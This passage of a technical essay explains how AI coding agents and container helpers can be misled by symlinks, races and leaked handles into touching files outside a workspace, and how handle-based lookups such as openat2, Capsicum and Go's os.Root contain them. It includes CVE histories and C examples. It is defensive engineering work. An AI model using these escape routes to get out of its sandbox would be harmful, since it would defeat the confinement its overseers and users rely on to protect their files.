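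The early developers also had few good tools. In the 2019 proposal for `openat2`, Sarai wrote that container runtimes had to keep symlinks within bounds themselves, and listed the first Kubernetes flaw and the `docker cp` flaw among those that kernel support could have mitigated. Linux added the call in 2020. The earlier lack of kernel support helps explain the first partial fixes, but it does not excuse code that still reused resolved paths in 2026.

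Another explanation is that container developers never agreed on whom they were defending against. In January 2026 Sarai said that runc had no real threat model, meaning no agreed definition of who the attacker is and what they can do. Most reported vulnerabilities had been "misconfiguration" bugs.

The `docker cp` bugs of 2014 received no CVE numbers because, as Sarai recalls, people thought that an attack through Docker's control interface was not a valid security bug. The seriousness of such a bug can also depend on the setup. Cullen considered the 2021 Kubernetes flaw most serious where administrators had restricted users' ability to mount host directories. In a default installation, it could only hide the misuse of rights that a user already had.

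But disagreement about the attacker cannot explain why a flaw returns after developers have accepted that it is a flaw. Passing paths as text explains this better. The Kubernetes team wrote in 2018 that the user must not be able to change the path between the check and the mount, and the flaw still returned. Flatpak's developers treat applications as untrusted and rated the April flaw critical, yet they had more link flaws to fix in August. The missing threat model probably explains why some flaws went unrecorded and why developers did not look for others.

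The two causes also reinforce each other. Until someone decides which paths an attacker can influence, nobody can know which lookups need a handle. That decision can go out of date, as it did with Hardy's compiler. Someone who uses `docker cp` to fetch a file from a container they made faces little risk from its contents, but the same command becomes riskier when an agent has been working in the container.

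### Limiting what the helper can be made to do

**Running the helper inside the same limits.** If the helper runs under the agent's limits, *H* is no larger than *A* and the kernel's test is the right one. This suits file tools, since editing a project file requires no more rights than the agent already has. Under these limits, the kernel would have refused Claude Code's write through the outward link. The application may still need wider rights for its own settings and records. A designer would then have to split it and confine only the part that opens files for the agent.

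Some helpers cannot work this way. The kubelet needs administrator rights to create mounts, and a backup program has to write somewhere that the agent can't. The limits must also come from outside the agent's control, and Docker's chroot did not meet that requirement.

**Passing a handle instead of a name.** In the version closest to Hardy's, the confined program opens the file and passes the descriptor to the helper. The kernel checks the confined program's own rights when it opens the file, and the helper never resolves the path. An agent that has only file tools cannot do this, because it has no process of its own to open the file.

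Alternatively, the helper can keep a handle to the workspace and resolve each name from there, as Docker now does for mount points. This keeps the operation inside the workspace, but *A* may be smaller than the workspace. If the workspace contains a configuration file that the agent must not change, a helper with wider rights can still write to it by mistake. A handle can also leak to the wrong process.

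A sandbox could also forbid only the links that point outside the workspace, which would break fewer projects than banning all symlinks. This rule would have forbidden the link in the Claude Code case, but it is hard to enforce because a relative link that points inside the workspace can point outside after someone moves the link. Some projects also need outward links, for example to a shared package store or a system-wide interpreter. NVIDIA's first fix restricted links and lasted only a few months.

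A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by dropping the operation, as NVIDIA did in its second fix. If a helper does not touch files under the agent's control, the agent cannot use those files to misdirect it, but users lose whatever the operation did.

A coding agent's file tools should run inside the sandbox wherever possible. Helpers that must stay outside, and any programs they call, should use handles from the first lookup to the last operation. A ban on outward links is a useful extra barrier, but it would not have protected Tymshare's billing file.

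## Resolving names from a directory that is already open

After several incomplete fixes, Kubernetes and Docker both adopted helpers that look up names starting from an open directory. The idea is older than containers and comes from research operating systems built on capabilities.

A capability, which Hardy came to prefer, is a reference that both names an object and permits its use, so a program without a capability for a file cannot request that file. Unix paths instead rely on ambient authority, under which a program may try any name and the kernel allows or refuses access based on which user is running the program. Ana's agent can therefore open her tax file even though nobody gave it a reference to it.

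*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the problem with the web browser, which has to process pages, scripts and images from untrusted sources yet runs with access to everything its user can reach. The paper also notes that a Unix file descriptor is already close to a capability, because a process cannot forge one but can inherit one or receive one from another process. However, a descriptor grants too many rights. Even a read-only descriptor lets its holder change the file's permissions, and a lookup that starts from a directory's descriptor can leave that directory through `..` or a link.

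### Capsicum removes the global names

Capsicum, which the group wrote for the FreeBSD operating system, restricts both. A process enters capability mode with one system call. The kernel then denies it access to every global namespace (a set of names that all processes share, such as absolute paths or process numbers). Child processes inherit the mode, and no process can leave it. `openat` still works, but only for files below the directory whose handle the caller supplies. With a handle on Ana's workspace, inode 500, the process can open `data/2026/input.csv` but not `../letters/tax.txt` or `/home/ana/letters/tax.txt`.

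Capsicum can also wrap a descriptor in a capability that lists which of about 60 rights the holder has. A process can derive a weaker capability from a stronger one but not the reverse. A launcher could therefore give a search tool a capability that allows only listing and reading.

The kernel enforces the ban on global paths inside its lookup function, `namei`, rather than by filtering system call arguments. Watson and colleagues give the example of running a program from an open descriptor. The kernel also opens the linker that loads the program's libraries, using a path stored in the program file. A filter that examined only the arguments would miss this lookup.

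A process that cannot name anything needs another way to get its first capability. According to capsicum-linux (2015), all capabilities in a pure capability system descend from an initial one that covers the whole machine. A Capsicum program can instead open what it needs while it still has ordinary rights, then enter capability mode. A file tool for an agent could open the workspace and enter capability mode before accepting its first request.

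Adapting a program to Capsicum can take little work. Watson and colleagues sandboxed the network tool `tcpdump` with around ten lines of code and the Chromium browser with about 100, while one of Chromium's sandboxes on another platform had needed 22,000. Capsicum's system calls ran only a few percent slower than the ordinary ones. But a coding agent's shell runs programs that nobody has adapted. A compiler, for example, opens headers, libraries and other programs by absolute path, and those calls would fail in capability mode. The mode therefore suits an agent's file tools better than its shell. A kernel rule such as Landlock suits the shell better because it can restrict unmodified programs.

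### A safe lookup, step by step

A program can also resolve names from a handle without entering capability mode, by walking the path itself. The programming language Go has included this in its standard library since version 1.24. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, introduced the feature, a type called `os.Root` that represents one directory and opens files only below it. On Unix, according to the source code published by Go (2024), the walk goes roughly as follows:

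1. Open the workspace directory once and keep the handle.
2. Split the requested path into components, and refuse it if it is absolute.
3. Open the first component from the handle without following symlinks. The directory this opens becomes the starting point for the next component.
4. If a component is a symlink, read its text, put the text in place of the link's name and continue. Refuse the path if the text is absolute.
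5. If a component is `..`, remove it together with the component before it and start again from the workspace handle. Refuse the path if there is no component before it.
6. Open the last component and return its descriptor.

The calling program then does all further work on that descriptor. If it needs the file's size or permissions, it gets them from the descriptor and not from the path.

Step 5 resembles lexical normalisation, which gave the wrong result for Ana's path `current/../2026/input.csv` because it cancelled `..` against a symlink. The walk avoids this error by replacing `current` with the link's text before it reaches `..`, which gives `data/2026/../2026/input.csv`. It then opens the first `2026` and finds a real directory. It can then remove `2026/..`, leaving `data/2026/input.csv`, which correctly leads to inode 512.

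A comment in the code explains why the walk starts again instead of stepping up to the parent: the directory may have moved since the program opened it. The first version of Capsicum banned `..` altogether because of a similar concern. Blocking `..` only at the top of the tree works for a single handle, but cooperating sandboxes could rearrange the tree to defeat that check. FreeBSD has since relaxed the ban and allows `..` as long as the walk stays below the handle.

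Restarts take time, and a hostile path could contain many `..` components. Go therefore abandons a lookup once it exceeds both 255 steps and eight restarts. It also follows at most eight symlinks, far fewer than the kernel does, so a path through a long chain of links may open normally but fail under `os.Root`.

Creating, deleting and renaming work differently because they change a directory entry and so must take a name. The program resolves the parent directory safely, then passes its handle and the last component of the path to a call such as `mkdirat`. A rename needs handles for both the source and destination parent directories. Someone can still change which file the last name refers to, but the handle fixes the directory where the operation takes place.

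### `openat2`: one walk that also checks

Since version 5.6, released in 2020, Linux can do the whole walk in a single system call. `openat2` takes a directory handle, a path and a structure that holds the options. The commit message for its containment rule, the Linux kernel's *namei*, traces the idea back to Capsicum through two earlier proposals for Linux. Five of the options matter for confinement:

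| Option | Effect on every component of the path | Error |
|---|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | The walk may not leave the tree below the handle. Absolute paths and absolute symlinks fail. | `EXDEV` for an escape, `EAGAIN` for a suspected race |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | The handle acts as the root directory. Absolute paths and links start there, and `..` has no effect there. | `EXDEV` for an escape, `EAGAIN` for a suspected race |
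| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | The walk may not follow any symlink or magic link. | `ELOOP` |
| `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` | The walk may not follow magic links. | `ELOOP` |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | The walk may not cross a mount, including a bind mount. | `EXDEV` |

`RESOLVE_BENEATH` and `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` both confine the walk, but they treat absolute links differently. If Ana's project contains a link to `/etc/hosts`, following it with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` returns an error, while `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` looks for `etc/hosts` inside the project. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` is right for a container image, where absolute links are meant to start from the image's top directory. In an ordinary project it finds no file or, worse, an unrelated one, so `RESOLVE_BENEATH` is usually the better choice for an agent's file tool.

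`RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` does not confine anything by itself because, as Sarai notes, an absolute path still starts at the process's own root and `..` still leads upwards. The Linux man-pages recommend letting users turn this option off unless a program needs it for a specific security purpose, because symlinks are common. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` and `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` currently block magic links too, but this may change, so the man-pages advise programs to request `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` explicitly.

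`EXDEV` under a confining option means the walk tried to leave the tree, so the program should refuse the request. `EAGAIN` means the kernel could not rule out an escape through `..` because something changed during the walk. According to a comment in SUSE's *openat2_linux.go* (2024), part of a Go library for safe path handling, a rename or mount anywhere on the system can trigger this error. It therefore usually does not indicate an escape attempt, and the program can repeat the call with the same options.

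Linux needed a new system call, `openat2`, because `openat` ignores options it does not recognise. Corbet explains that if a program asked an older kernel for containment through `openat`, the kernel would ignore the request and open the file anyway. `openat2` returns an error for an unknown option. Programmers still overlook this difference. In June 2026, *remove broken O_RESOLVE_BENEATH fallback for Linux* (Sarai, 2026) removed code in the file-copying program rsync that relied on `openat` for containment.

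The following C function opens a file for reading inside a workspace:

```c
#define _GNU_SOURCE
#include <errno.h>
#include <fcntl.h>
#include <linux/openat2.h>
#include <sys/syscall.h>
#include <unistd.h>

/* root is a handle on the workspace, opened before the agent starts */
int open_in_workspace(int root, const char *name)
{
    struct open_how how = {
        .flags   = O_RDONLY | O_CLOEXEC,
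        .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS,
    };
    int fd = -1;

    for (int tries = 0; tries < 128; tries++) {
        fd = syscall(SYS_openat2, root, name, &how, sizeof(how));
        if (fd >= 0 || errno != EAGAIN)
            break;              /* repeat only after a suspected race */
    }
    return fd;                  /* -1 means refuse; never retry with open() */
}
```

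The initialiser sets every unlisted field to zero, which matters because later kernels may add fields. The function uses `syscall` because glibc, the usual C library on Linux, has no wrapper for `openat2`. The limit of 128 tries is deliberately high because runc's first limit of 32 proved too low on a busy machine. A kernel older than 5.6 lacks the call and returns an error, so the tool stops working there instead of running without confinement. Falling back to plain `open` after an error would repeat the mistake in Anthropic's file server, whose error handler turned a refusal into an approval.

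### The same switch under both designs

Take the earlier race, in which another process replaces `data` with an outward symlink while a file tool handles a request for `data/2026/input.csv`, and suppose that the outside directory has its own `2026/input.csv`. The path guard needs two walks and the handle design only one. The outcome depends on when the replacement happens:

| Moment of the replacement | Path guard | Handle design |
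|---|---|---|
| Before any walk begins | The guard finds the outside path and refuses it | The kernel meets the link and returns `EXDEV` |
| After the check, but before the opening walk reaches `data` | The kernel follows the link and opens the outside file | There was no earlier check to go out of date; the kernel meets the link and returns `EXDEV` |
| After the opening walk has entered the old `data` | The tool gets inode 512 | The tool gets inode 512 |
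| After the open | The tool keeps inode 512 | The tool keeps inode 512 |

The designs differ only in the second row. On the guard's second walk, the kernel has no record of the workspace, so it follows the new link. In the handle design, the kernel has a record of where the workspace begins and applies the rule to whichever link is present when it resolves the name.

If the new link points to another directory inside the workspace, `openat2` follows it and returns whatever file is there, which may not be the intended one. In Sarai's terms, the design gives regular path safety but not strict path safety.

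### What the design guarantees

We argue for the handle design one component at a time. Let *d*₀ be the workspace directory and *d*ᵢ the file or directory the walk has reached after *i* steps. We claim that every *d*ᵢ belongs to the workspace.

It holds for *d*₀. Suppose it holds for *d*ᵢ₋₁. The next component can then be one of three things:

- An ordinary entry in *d*ᵢ₋₁ lies below *d*ᵢ₋₁, so it belongs to the workspace as well.
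- A symlink adds further components, which have to obey the same rules. If its text is absolute, the walk fails.
- `..` counts only if the kernel can confirm that the parent is still at or below *d*₀. Otherwise the walk fails.

The claim therefore holds for the file at the end of the walk. The argument does not depend on the tree staying unchanged, because each step looks up one name in a directory that the kernel has already reached, and changes elsewhere in the tree cannot turn that directory into a different one. However, every ordinary entry counts as part of the workspace, even if a hard link or mount makes it lead to an outside file. The argument also does not cover the case where somebody outside the sandbox moves a directory out of the workspace during the walk.

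One of the three premises behind the guarantee is that the kernel walks the path correctly. When a library does the walking, the library must be correct too. For example, Go (2026) fixed an escape from `os.Root` in July 2026.

The starting handle also has to refer to the right directory. The program gets it by opening a path in the ordinary way, and `os.Root` follows symlinks in that path. Ana can safely open `/home/ana/project` because her agent cannot change entries in `/home/ana`. But if she later starts a second agent in `project/data`, the first agent may already have replaced `data` with a symlink. The launcher has to open the directory before any agent can change the path to it, or check afterwards that the handle refers to the directory she meant.

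The third premise, that every operation uses handles, is the hardest to meet. `openat2` limits a single call, not the handle, so a program can pass the same handle to plain `openat`, and the kernel will follow `..` and outward links as usual. FreeBSD has a stronger option. Johnston (2026), in *file*, describes a flag that a program sets on a directory's descriptor to keep every later lookup from that descriptor below the directory. According to FreeBSD's manual, duplicates of the descriptor and directories opened from it keep the flag. A handle with this flag behaves much more like a capability, because the programmer doesn't have to remember to apply the limit on each call.

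`openat2` and similar calls keep a program inside the tree only if it uses them. An untrusted process can call `open` instead. `openat2` and similar calls therefore belong in the file tools and trusted helpers that resolve paths supplied by the agent, but the agent's shell needs separate confinement.

### Why trying again gains nothing

Dean and Hu proved that no sequence of `access` and `open` calls is safe, assuming that no single call both performs the check and returns a descriptor. `openat2` checks containment and returns a descriptor in one call, so their proof does not apply to it.

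If the premises of the handle design hold, no order of events leads to an escape. The agent's chance of success is therefore zero, however many times it tries, however fast it is, however many processors it has and however well it learns from failures. This means a defender doesn't need to estimate the attacker's skill, which the defences of 2004 and 2008 got wrong.

An agent can still cause failures by continually renaming directories, because lookups that contain `..` may return `EAGAIN` until the program gives up. This does little harm to anyone else when the agent's own request fails, but a backup or security scan of the same tree may fail too. Such a program should report the files it could not open rather than skip them silently.

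Repeating one request against `openat2` gains an agent nothing, but the agent can also send a thousand different requests to look for an operation that still uses a path. For a file tool, it is therefore more useful to count these operations than to measure how often an attack on one of them succeeds.

### The available implementations

libpathrs, Sarai's library for Linux, separates finding a file from opening it. The program first creates a root handle for the tree. A lookup from that root returns a descriptor which, as libpathrs explains, identifies the file but has to be upgraded before the program can read or write through it. The program can thus examine what it has found before it opens the contents. The library uses `openat2` where the kernel has it and otherwise imitates `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` with its own walk, which it checks with the help of `/proc`. Sarai's slides call writing such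 a walk "very finicky". According to libpathrs' *pathrs 0.2.5*, the library should in theory run on kernels as old as 2.6.39, but its developers strongly recommend at least 5.6, and only 6.8 and later support all of its protections.

Go's `os.Root` works on more systems. On Unix it follows links that stay inside the tree but refuses every absolute link, even one that points back into the workspace. On Windows it holds open a handle to the directory, which prevents anyone from renaming or deleting it. But in Go programs compiled for a JavaScript environment, `os.Root` uses the file functions of Node.js, which has no equivalent of `openat`. Neil warns that it is open to TOCTOU races there.

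cap-std offers the same kind of directory object for Rust on Linux, macOS, FreeBSD and Windows. It treats absolute paths as errors, whereas libpathrs reads them from the root handle. On recent Linux and FreeBSD kernels it usually opens a file with one system call. Elsewhere it opens each component separately, so that the path `red/green/blue` takes five calls: three to open the components and two to close the handles it no longer needs.

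WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, has this approach built in. WebAssembly is a format for programs that run inside a host program, called the runtime, and WASI defines how they access files. A WASI program has no global paths. The runtime gives it handles to chosen directories, and it opens everything else from those. The protection depends on the runtime, and Neil notes that not every implementation fully supports the filesystem sandbox.

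FreeBSD's older option, `O_BENEATH`, let a path leave the tree as long as it came back, according to the commit message *Add O_RESOLVE_BENEATH and AT_RESOLVE_BENEATH to mimic Linux' RESOLVE_BENEATH*. A contributor on FreeBSD's bug tracker pointed out that a sandbox should not reveal anything about the directories above it. A path that leaves and returns can reveal that the outside names in it exist, because it works only if they do. According to the Linux man-pages, `O_BENEATH` also had a well-known bug that made it effectively insecure. FreeBSD 13 replaced it with `O_RESOLVE_BENEATH`, which is now equivalent to Linux's `RESOLVE_BENEATH`.

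macOS has an option with the same name. Tridgell (2026), in *syscall*, describes its rule as the same as Linux's and started using it in rsync in April 2026. Apple's *bsd/man/man2/open.2* documents an older option, `O_NOFOLLOW_ANY`, that refuses a path if any component is a symlink.

| Implementation | Platform | Treatment of links | On older or other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| libpathrs | Linux | Follows links inside the root; reads absolute links from the root | Own walk, checked through `/proc` |
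| `os.Root` | Unix, Windows and others | Follows relative links that stay inside; refuses absolute ones | Own walk from the handle; races remain possible under Node.js |
| cap-std | Linux, macOS, FreeBSD, Windows | Follows links that stay inside; refuses those that lead out | Opens each component separately |
| WASI | Any system with a WASI runtime | Meant to keep every lookup inside the given directories | Depends on the runtime |
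| `O_RESOLVE_BENEATH` | FreeBSD 13 and later | As `RESOLVE_BENEATH` on Linux | `O_BENEATH`, which is unsafe |
| `O_RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Recent macOS | As `RESOLVE_BENEATH` on Linux | `O_NOFOLLOW_ANY`, which refuses all symlinks but does not confine `..` |

A developer choosing among these should check what happens when the kernel lacks the feature. In March 2026, the Zig programming language added a containment option to its file functions for FreeBSD and macOS. Zig ignores the option on operating systems that do not support it (Kelley, 2026, *std.Io.Dir*). A program that relies on it may therefore be confined on a developer's Mac and unconfined on a server, with no error on either.

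### Why programs still pass strings

Linux has had `openat2` for more than six years, and libraries hide most of its difficulties. Adoption is still slow, mainly because programs are built around paths as strings. A user can type a path or save it in a configuration file, and a program can log it or pass it to another program. A descriptor is a number that is valid only within a process that holds it, until that process closes it. According to early libpathrs documentation, using the new call safely requires programmers to significantly restructure how they handle paths. Replacing one `open` with `openat2` achieves little if the surrounding function still derives other paths from a string and passes one to a library.

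Preserving existing behaviour is also difficult. runc used to accept paths through dangling symlinks, whose targets do not exist, and would create the missing directories. Some users depended on this, but Sarai found it hard to reproduce with descriptors. runc now expands the path first and then treats the result as though the user had supplied it. This is safe only because runc resolves the expanded path again from a handle.

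Libraries may also lack an operation that a program needs. The first version of `os.Root` could open, create and remove files but could not rename them or delete a whole directory tree. Go's current source includes both operations. Yet *osroot* (2026), a small package of helpers built on `os.Root`, still listed them as missing in July 2026 and recommended using the ordinary functions with a lexical check instead. A program that followed this advice could read files safely but would have a check-then-use race whenever it renamed one.

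Neil's rule of thumb is that any code that joins a fixed directory to a name from outside should probably use `os.Root`. An agent's file tool joins paths this way on nearly every request.

The clearest public adopters of this approach are programs that run underneath agents or alongside them. Docker Engine uses `os.Root` to create mount points, runc uses a Go version of libpathrs, and rsync now relies on the kernel for containment on Linux, FreeBSD and macOS. Sarai's list of remaining tasks for runc includes a deeper audit of all its path-based code. Anthropic's filesystem server for MCP, one of agents' own file tools, was still a path guard in September 2026.

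This is partly because that server, like many other MCP servers, runs on Node.js, which lacks `openat`. Their developers therefore cannot build the handle design from the standard file functions. They would have to add a small native component that opens files and returns descriptors, or run the file tools inside the agent's sandbox. Making one of these changes is worth the effort once the agent also has a shell that can write to the same directory.

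## What a held directory does not protect against

The handle design assumes that the walk follows the rules, that it starts from the right directory, and that every operation goes through handles. Each of these assumptions has failed in released software. Even when all three hold, the design does not protect files that have names both inside and outside the workspace.

### A handle that nobody meant to pass on

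In January 2024 runc's developers fixed a flaw known as Leaky Vessels (CVE-2024-21626). While runc starts a process in a container, it keeps some descriptors open for its own use. According to OSV's *GHSA-xr7r-f8xq-vfvv* (2024), versions up to 1.1.11 leaked one of them, and an attacker could use it to give the new process a working directory on the host. The process had the container's root directory and mounts, so its absolute paths stayed in the container, but its relative paths started from the working directory on the host.

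The flaw had a severity score of 8.6. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-21626* (2024), a malicious image could also exploit it, and some variants of the attack could overwrite programs on the host. Version 1.1.12 fixed it. NVD classes it as a descriptor leak rather than as path traversal.

An agent with a leaked directory handle can use it to try to open files below that directory. The container's mounts don't block access, because the lookup starts from the handle. The kernel still checks ordinary permissions on the files, but an agent that runs under Ana's user ID passes those checks. A leaked path shows only that a file may exist, and the agent still has to get the kernel to open it.

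In a strict capability system such as Capsicum's capability mode, the handles a process holds are its entire filesystem policy. If *T*(*h*) is the file that handle *h* refers to, or the whole tree below it if *h* refers to a directory, the process can reach

*R* = *T*(*h*₁) ∪ *T*(*h*₂) ∪ … ∪ *T*(*h*ₙ)

One extra handle adds its whole tree to *R*, even if the others are well chosen. If Ana's launcher opens `/home/ana` to look for her project and doesn't close it before starting the agent, the agent inherits that handle and can reach her letters.

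The policy is also easy to inspect, because Linux lists every process's open descriptors in `/proc`. Closing unneeded descriptors just before the agent starts keeps it from inheriting any that a library opened without the close-on-exec flag. The launcher should check the working directory separately, because closing descriptors does not change it.

### Operations that still take a name

`openat2` only opens files. The Linux calls for deleting, renaming and changing permissions do not accept its containment options. *Securing Path Resolution*, Sarai's slides from before Linux adopted `openat2`, already gives this as one reason it is hard to use correctly. The 2026 slides still include the warning that "every pathname syscall is potentially dangerous".

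Giving such a call a safely opened parent directory and the last component of the path works only if that last part really is a single component, because the kernel would walk anything longer without the containment rule. A function that deletes a file can enforce this:

```c
/* dir: a handle from a confined openat2 call
   name: the last component of the requested path */
int remove_entry(int dir, const char *name)
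{
    if (name[0] == '\0' || strchr(name, '/') ||
        strcmp(name, ".") == 0 || strcmp(name, "..") == 0) {
        errno = EINVAL;
        return -1;
    }
    return unlinkat(dir, name, 0);
}
```

Changing permissions is harder to confine than deleting, because the kernel normally follows a symlink at the end of a path. Programs can pass a flag that should prevent this, and the `Chmod` method of Go's `os.Root` relied on it. *Go 1.26.2 and Go 1.25.9 are released with 10 security fixes* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that Linux's `fchmodat` call silently ignores that flag (CVE-2026-32282).

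`Chmod` checked its target first and refused a symlink that led outside. The flaw therefore mattered only if someone replaced the target between that check and the permission change. This is a check-then-use race, which the library was built to avoid. Go's documentation had warned of a race in this method but described it as affecting the link itself, when on Linux it could affect the file the link pointed to. `Chmod` now uses `fchmodat2`, a newer call that supports the flag. On kernels without that call, it uses the open file's entry in `/proc`.

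Directory listings had a similar flaw. When a program listed a directory it had opened through `os.Root`, Go looked up each entry's size and other details by its full path. If someone had replaced a directory on that path with a symlink, the details came from a file elsewhere (CVE-2026-27139). According to *Go 1.26.1 and Go 1.25.8 are released with 5 CVE fixes* (Coopersmith, 2026), an attacker could learn whether an outside file existed and how large it was, but could not read or change it. Go now looks up the details with `fstatat`, which can start from a directory handle.

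KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines under Kubernetes, lost the protection after opening the path. Its `safepath` package opened the last component without following symlinks, so if that component was a symlink, the descriptor referred to the link itself. Other functions in the package then used the descriptor through its magic link in `/proc`, with calls that do follow symlinks. According to GCVE's June 2026 entry, this defeated the protection. A program can avoid the problem by using the descriptor to check whether it has opened a symlink, and stopping if it has.

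`os.Root` can create a symlink that points outside the root, because its `Symlink` method does not validate the target. `os.Root` will not follow that link later, but a backup program that opens files by path will. A file tool that lets an agent create links needs its own rule about where they may point.

### Libraries that walk the path themselves

A library that splits paths into components has to interpret every way of writing a path exactly as the kernel does. In `os.Root`, a trailing slash caused two escapes.

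In the first, CVE-2025-22873, the last component of the path kept its trailing slash, so the library's test for `..` did not match `../`. OSV's *CVE-2025-22873* (2026) rates the severity at only 3.8, because a program could open the directory just above the root but not the files in it or any directory further up. Go fixed this by removing slashes from the components and handling trailing ones separately.

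The second was CVE-2026-39822, an escape that Go fixed in July 2026. On Unix, if a name ends in a slash, the kernel follows a symlink in the last position even when the call asks it not to. `os.Root` had not allowed for this, so it could follow a final symlink out of the root. According to the Go team's announcement, which Coopersmith (2026) forwarded to oss-security, versions 1.26.5 and 1.25.12 clean the name before passing it to the kernel. The escape did not require winning a race, because a suitable link could be in the directory for weeks before the call. `remove_entry` rejects any name that contains a slash. `os.Root` can't be that strict because it tries to treat trailing slashes as ordinary file functions do.

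The WebAssembly runtime Wasmtime had a sandbox escape in 2026 involving trailing slashes in paths or symlinks. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* rates it 8.8 and lists patches for four release lines. In 2024, another runtime, Wasmer, let a symlink in a granted directory lead outside it. Wasmtime blocked the same call at the time, according to GCVE's *GHSA-55f3-3qvg-8pv5* (2024). Both runtimes offer programs the same WASI interface, so a user cannot tell from the interface alone how well a runtime confines programs.

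A runtime can also resolve a path correctly but grant the wrong rights to the file. Wasmtime can give a program a directory whose files it may read but not write. Before the fixes in versions 24.0.9, 36.0.10 and 44.0.2 of their respective release lines, Wasmtime did not treat opening a file in a way that empties it as a write. A program could therefore erase files that the host meant to protect, without leaving its directory. OSV's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.5.

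All of this assumes that the program can reach files only through the runtime. The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) lists two critical memory flaws, found with language models, that broke this assumption.

### Protection that some platforms lack

The uutils project wrote a module, `safe_traversal`, that walks directory trees from handles, but enabled it only on Linux. macOS and FreeBSD also have the necessary calls, but the same tools remained open to symlink races there, which testing only on Linux would not have revealed. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Uucore package* traces the finding to Zellic's audit for Canonical. The flaw, CVE-2026-35362, had a low severity score of 3.6, and version 0.6.0 fixed it, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-35362* (2026).

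rsync's mistake went in the other direction. On Linux it tried `openat2` first. For kernels too old to have that call, its developers had added a fallback that passed `O_RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the containment flag from FreeBSD and macOS, to the older `openat`, which on Linux would have ignored it and opened the file with no containment at all.

The fallback was a risk, though there was no known escape through it. Linux does not define the flag, so the compiler normally leaves the fallback out, but somebody could have defined it, perhaps for a modified kernel. Sarai's patch of 1 June 2026 deletes the fallback, so on older kernels rsync relies on its own walk from a handle. That walk refuses all symlinks and, after another patch in the series, all `..` components. On very old systems that lack the calls for such a walk, rsync still joins the two paths as text and opens the result.

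The patch also corrects a test program that checked whether the kernel supported containment. The program opened the current directory with the flag set and reported support if the open succeeded, but the open also succeeds on a kernel that ignores the flag. A better test tries to open something that containment must refuse, such as the parent of a temporary directory, and fails if the open succeeds. A file tool can run a test like this each time it starts and refuse to serve requests if the parent opens.

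`os.Root` is weaker under Node.js and on the Plan 9 operating system, where it stores the directory's name instead of holding a handle. If someone renames the directory, later operations no longer follow it. Plan 9 has no symlinks, so the lexical check that `os.Root` uses there is more reasonable than it would be on Linux.

### Files that are inside by name only

Go's documentation says that methods on `os.Root` do not prohibit crossing "filesystem boundaries, Linux bind mounts, /proc special files", or "access to Unix device files". Neil explains that this is because `os.Root` is meant to defend against things that ordinary users can create, such as symlinks, but not things that require administrator rights, such as bind mounts.

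Hard links do not fit this division, because ordinary users can create them. The walk treats them as ordinary entries, so no containment rule applies. GCVE's April 2026 entry describes this problem in ONNX, a format for exchanging machine-learning models. A check on model files rejected symlinks but did not count a file's names, so hard links passed as regular files.

Linux does not allow hard links from one mount to another, so the agent cannot link `tax.txt` into Ana's project if her sandbox mounts the project separately. Existing hard links are more likely to cause trouble. The JavaScript package manager pnpm can hard-link files from a shared store into each project that uses them. If the agent edits one of these files in place, it also changes the file in the store and in every other project linked to it, even though the agent used only paths inside the workspace.

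A file tool can replace a file that has several names instead of refusing to write to it. The tool writes the new contents to a temporary file in the same directory and renames that file over the old entry, using a handle for both steps. The name in the workspace then refers to a new inode, while the outside name keeps the old contents. This also separates `notes.txt` from `draft.txt` in Ana's project, which she may not want, and the agent can still read an outside file through its name in the workspace.

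Hard links and renames also let programs overwrite read-only files in Wasmtime. A host can give a program one directory with read-only files and another with writable ones. When the program linked or renamed a file from the first into the second, Wasmtime checked its permissions on the directories but not whether the file permissions matched. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime-Wasi package* describes how the program could then overwrite the file through the second directory. This worked because Wasmtime attached file permissions to directories, while a file's contents belong to its inode, which stays the same when the file is linked or renamed. OSV's *CVE-2026-58494* (2026) rates the flaw 6.5 and lists the first fixed versions as 24.0.11, 36.0.12, 45.0.3 and 46.0.1.

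A device file is a name for a piece of hardware or a kernel service. Reading or writing it acts on that device, not on the workspace's disk. On Linux, creating one for real hardware takes administrator rights, but a workspace can contain one if an administrator unpacked an archive or container image that included it. Mounting the workspace with the `nodev` option makes the kernel refuse to open device files there. With libpathrs, a program can also check that it has found a regular file before opening it to read or write.

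Windows reserves certain names, such as COM1, for devices. `os.Root` rejects them. Wasmtime also rejected them, but GitLab's *CVE-2024-51745* (2024) records that Wasmtime's list omitted spellings with superscript digits, so a program with access to any directory could reach some of the computer's devices.

### Do these designs only move the bugs?

A sceptic could say that handles merely move the bugs from applications into libraries. `os.Root` appeared in early 2025 and had at least four published flaws by July 2026:

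| Flaw | Did something have to change during the operation? | What the flaw exposed outside the root |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-22873 | No | The parent directory itself |
| CVE-2026-27139 | Yes | Details such as a file's size |
| CVE-2026-32282 | Yes | A file's permissions |
| CVE-2026-39822 | No | Files and directories that a final symlink led to |

Using a held directory can move bugs from the file tool into the library it relies on, and the result can be worse for a while. An agent may need many attempts to win a race, but it can exploit an unpatched error in handling slashes on the first attempt. An error in a shared library also affects every program that uses it. Go compiles its standard library into each program, so installing a new version of Go does not fix a file tool built in June 2026. The tool's developer has to rebuild and release it.

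The two races in the table came from remnants of the older design in a Go library that had otherwise abandoned it, so they do not count against handles. In one case the library looked up file details by full path, and in the other it checked a target before acting on it by name. The repairs made the lookup and the enforcement of the rule a single step again.

The two slash errors do belong to the new design, since a path guard that leaves the whole walk to the kernel has no need to split the path. Once a patch makes the library handle a spelling correctly, though, an agent gets the same refusal however many times it tries that spelling. Anthropic's fix for the string-prefix test left the check-then-use gap open, and no better comparison can close it while a shell can change the tree between the check and the open.

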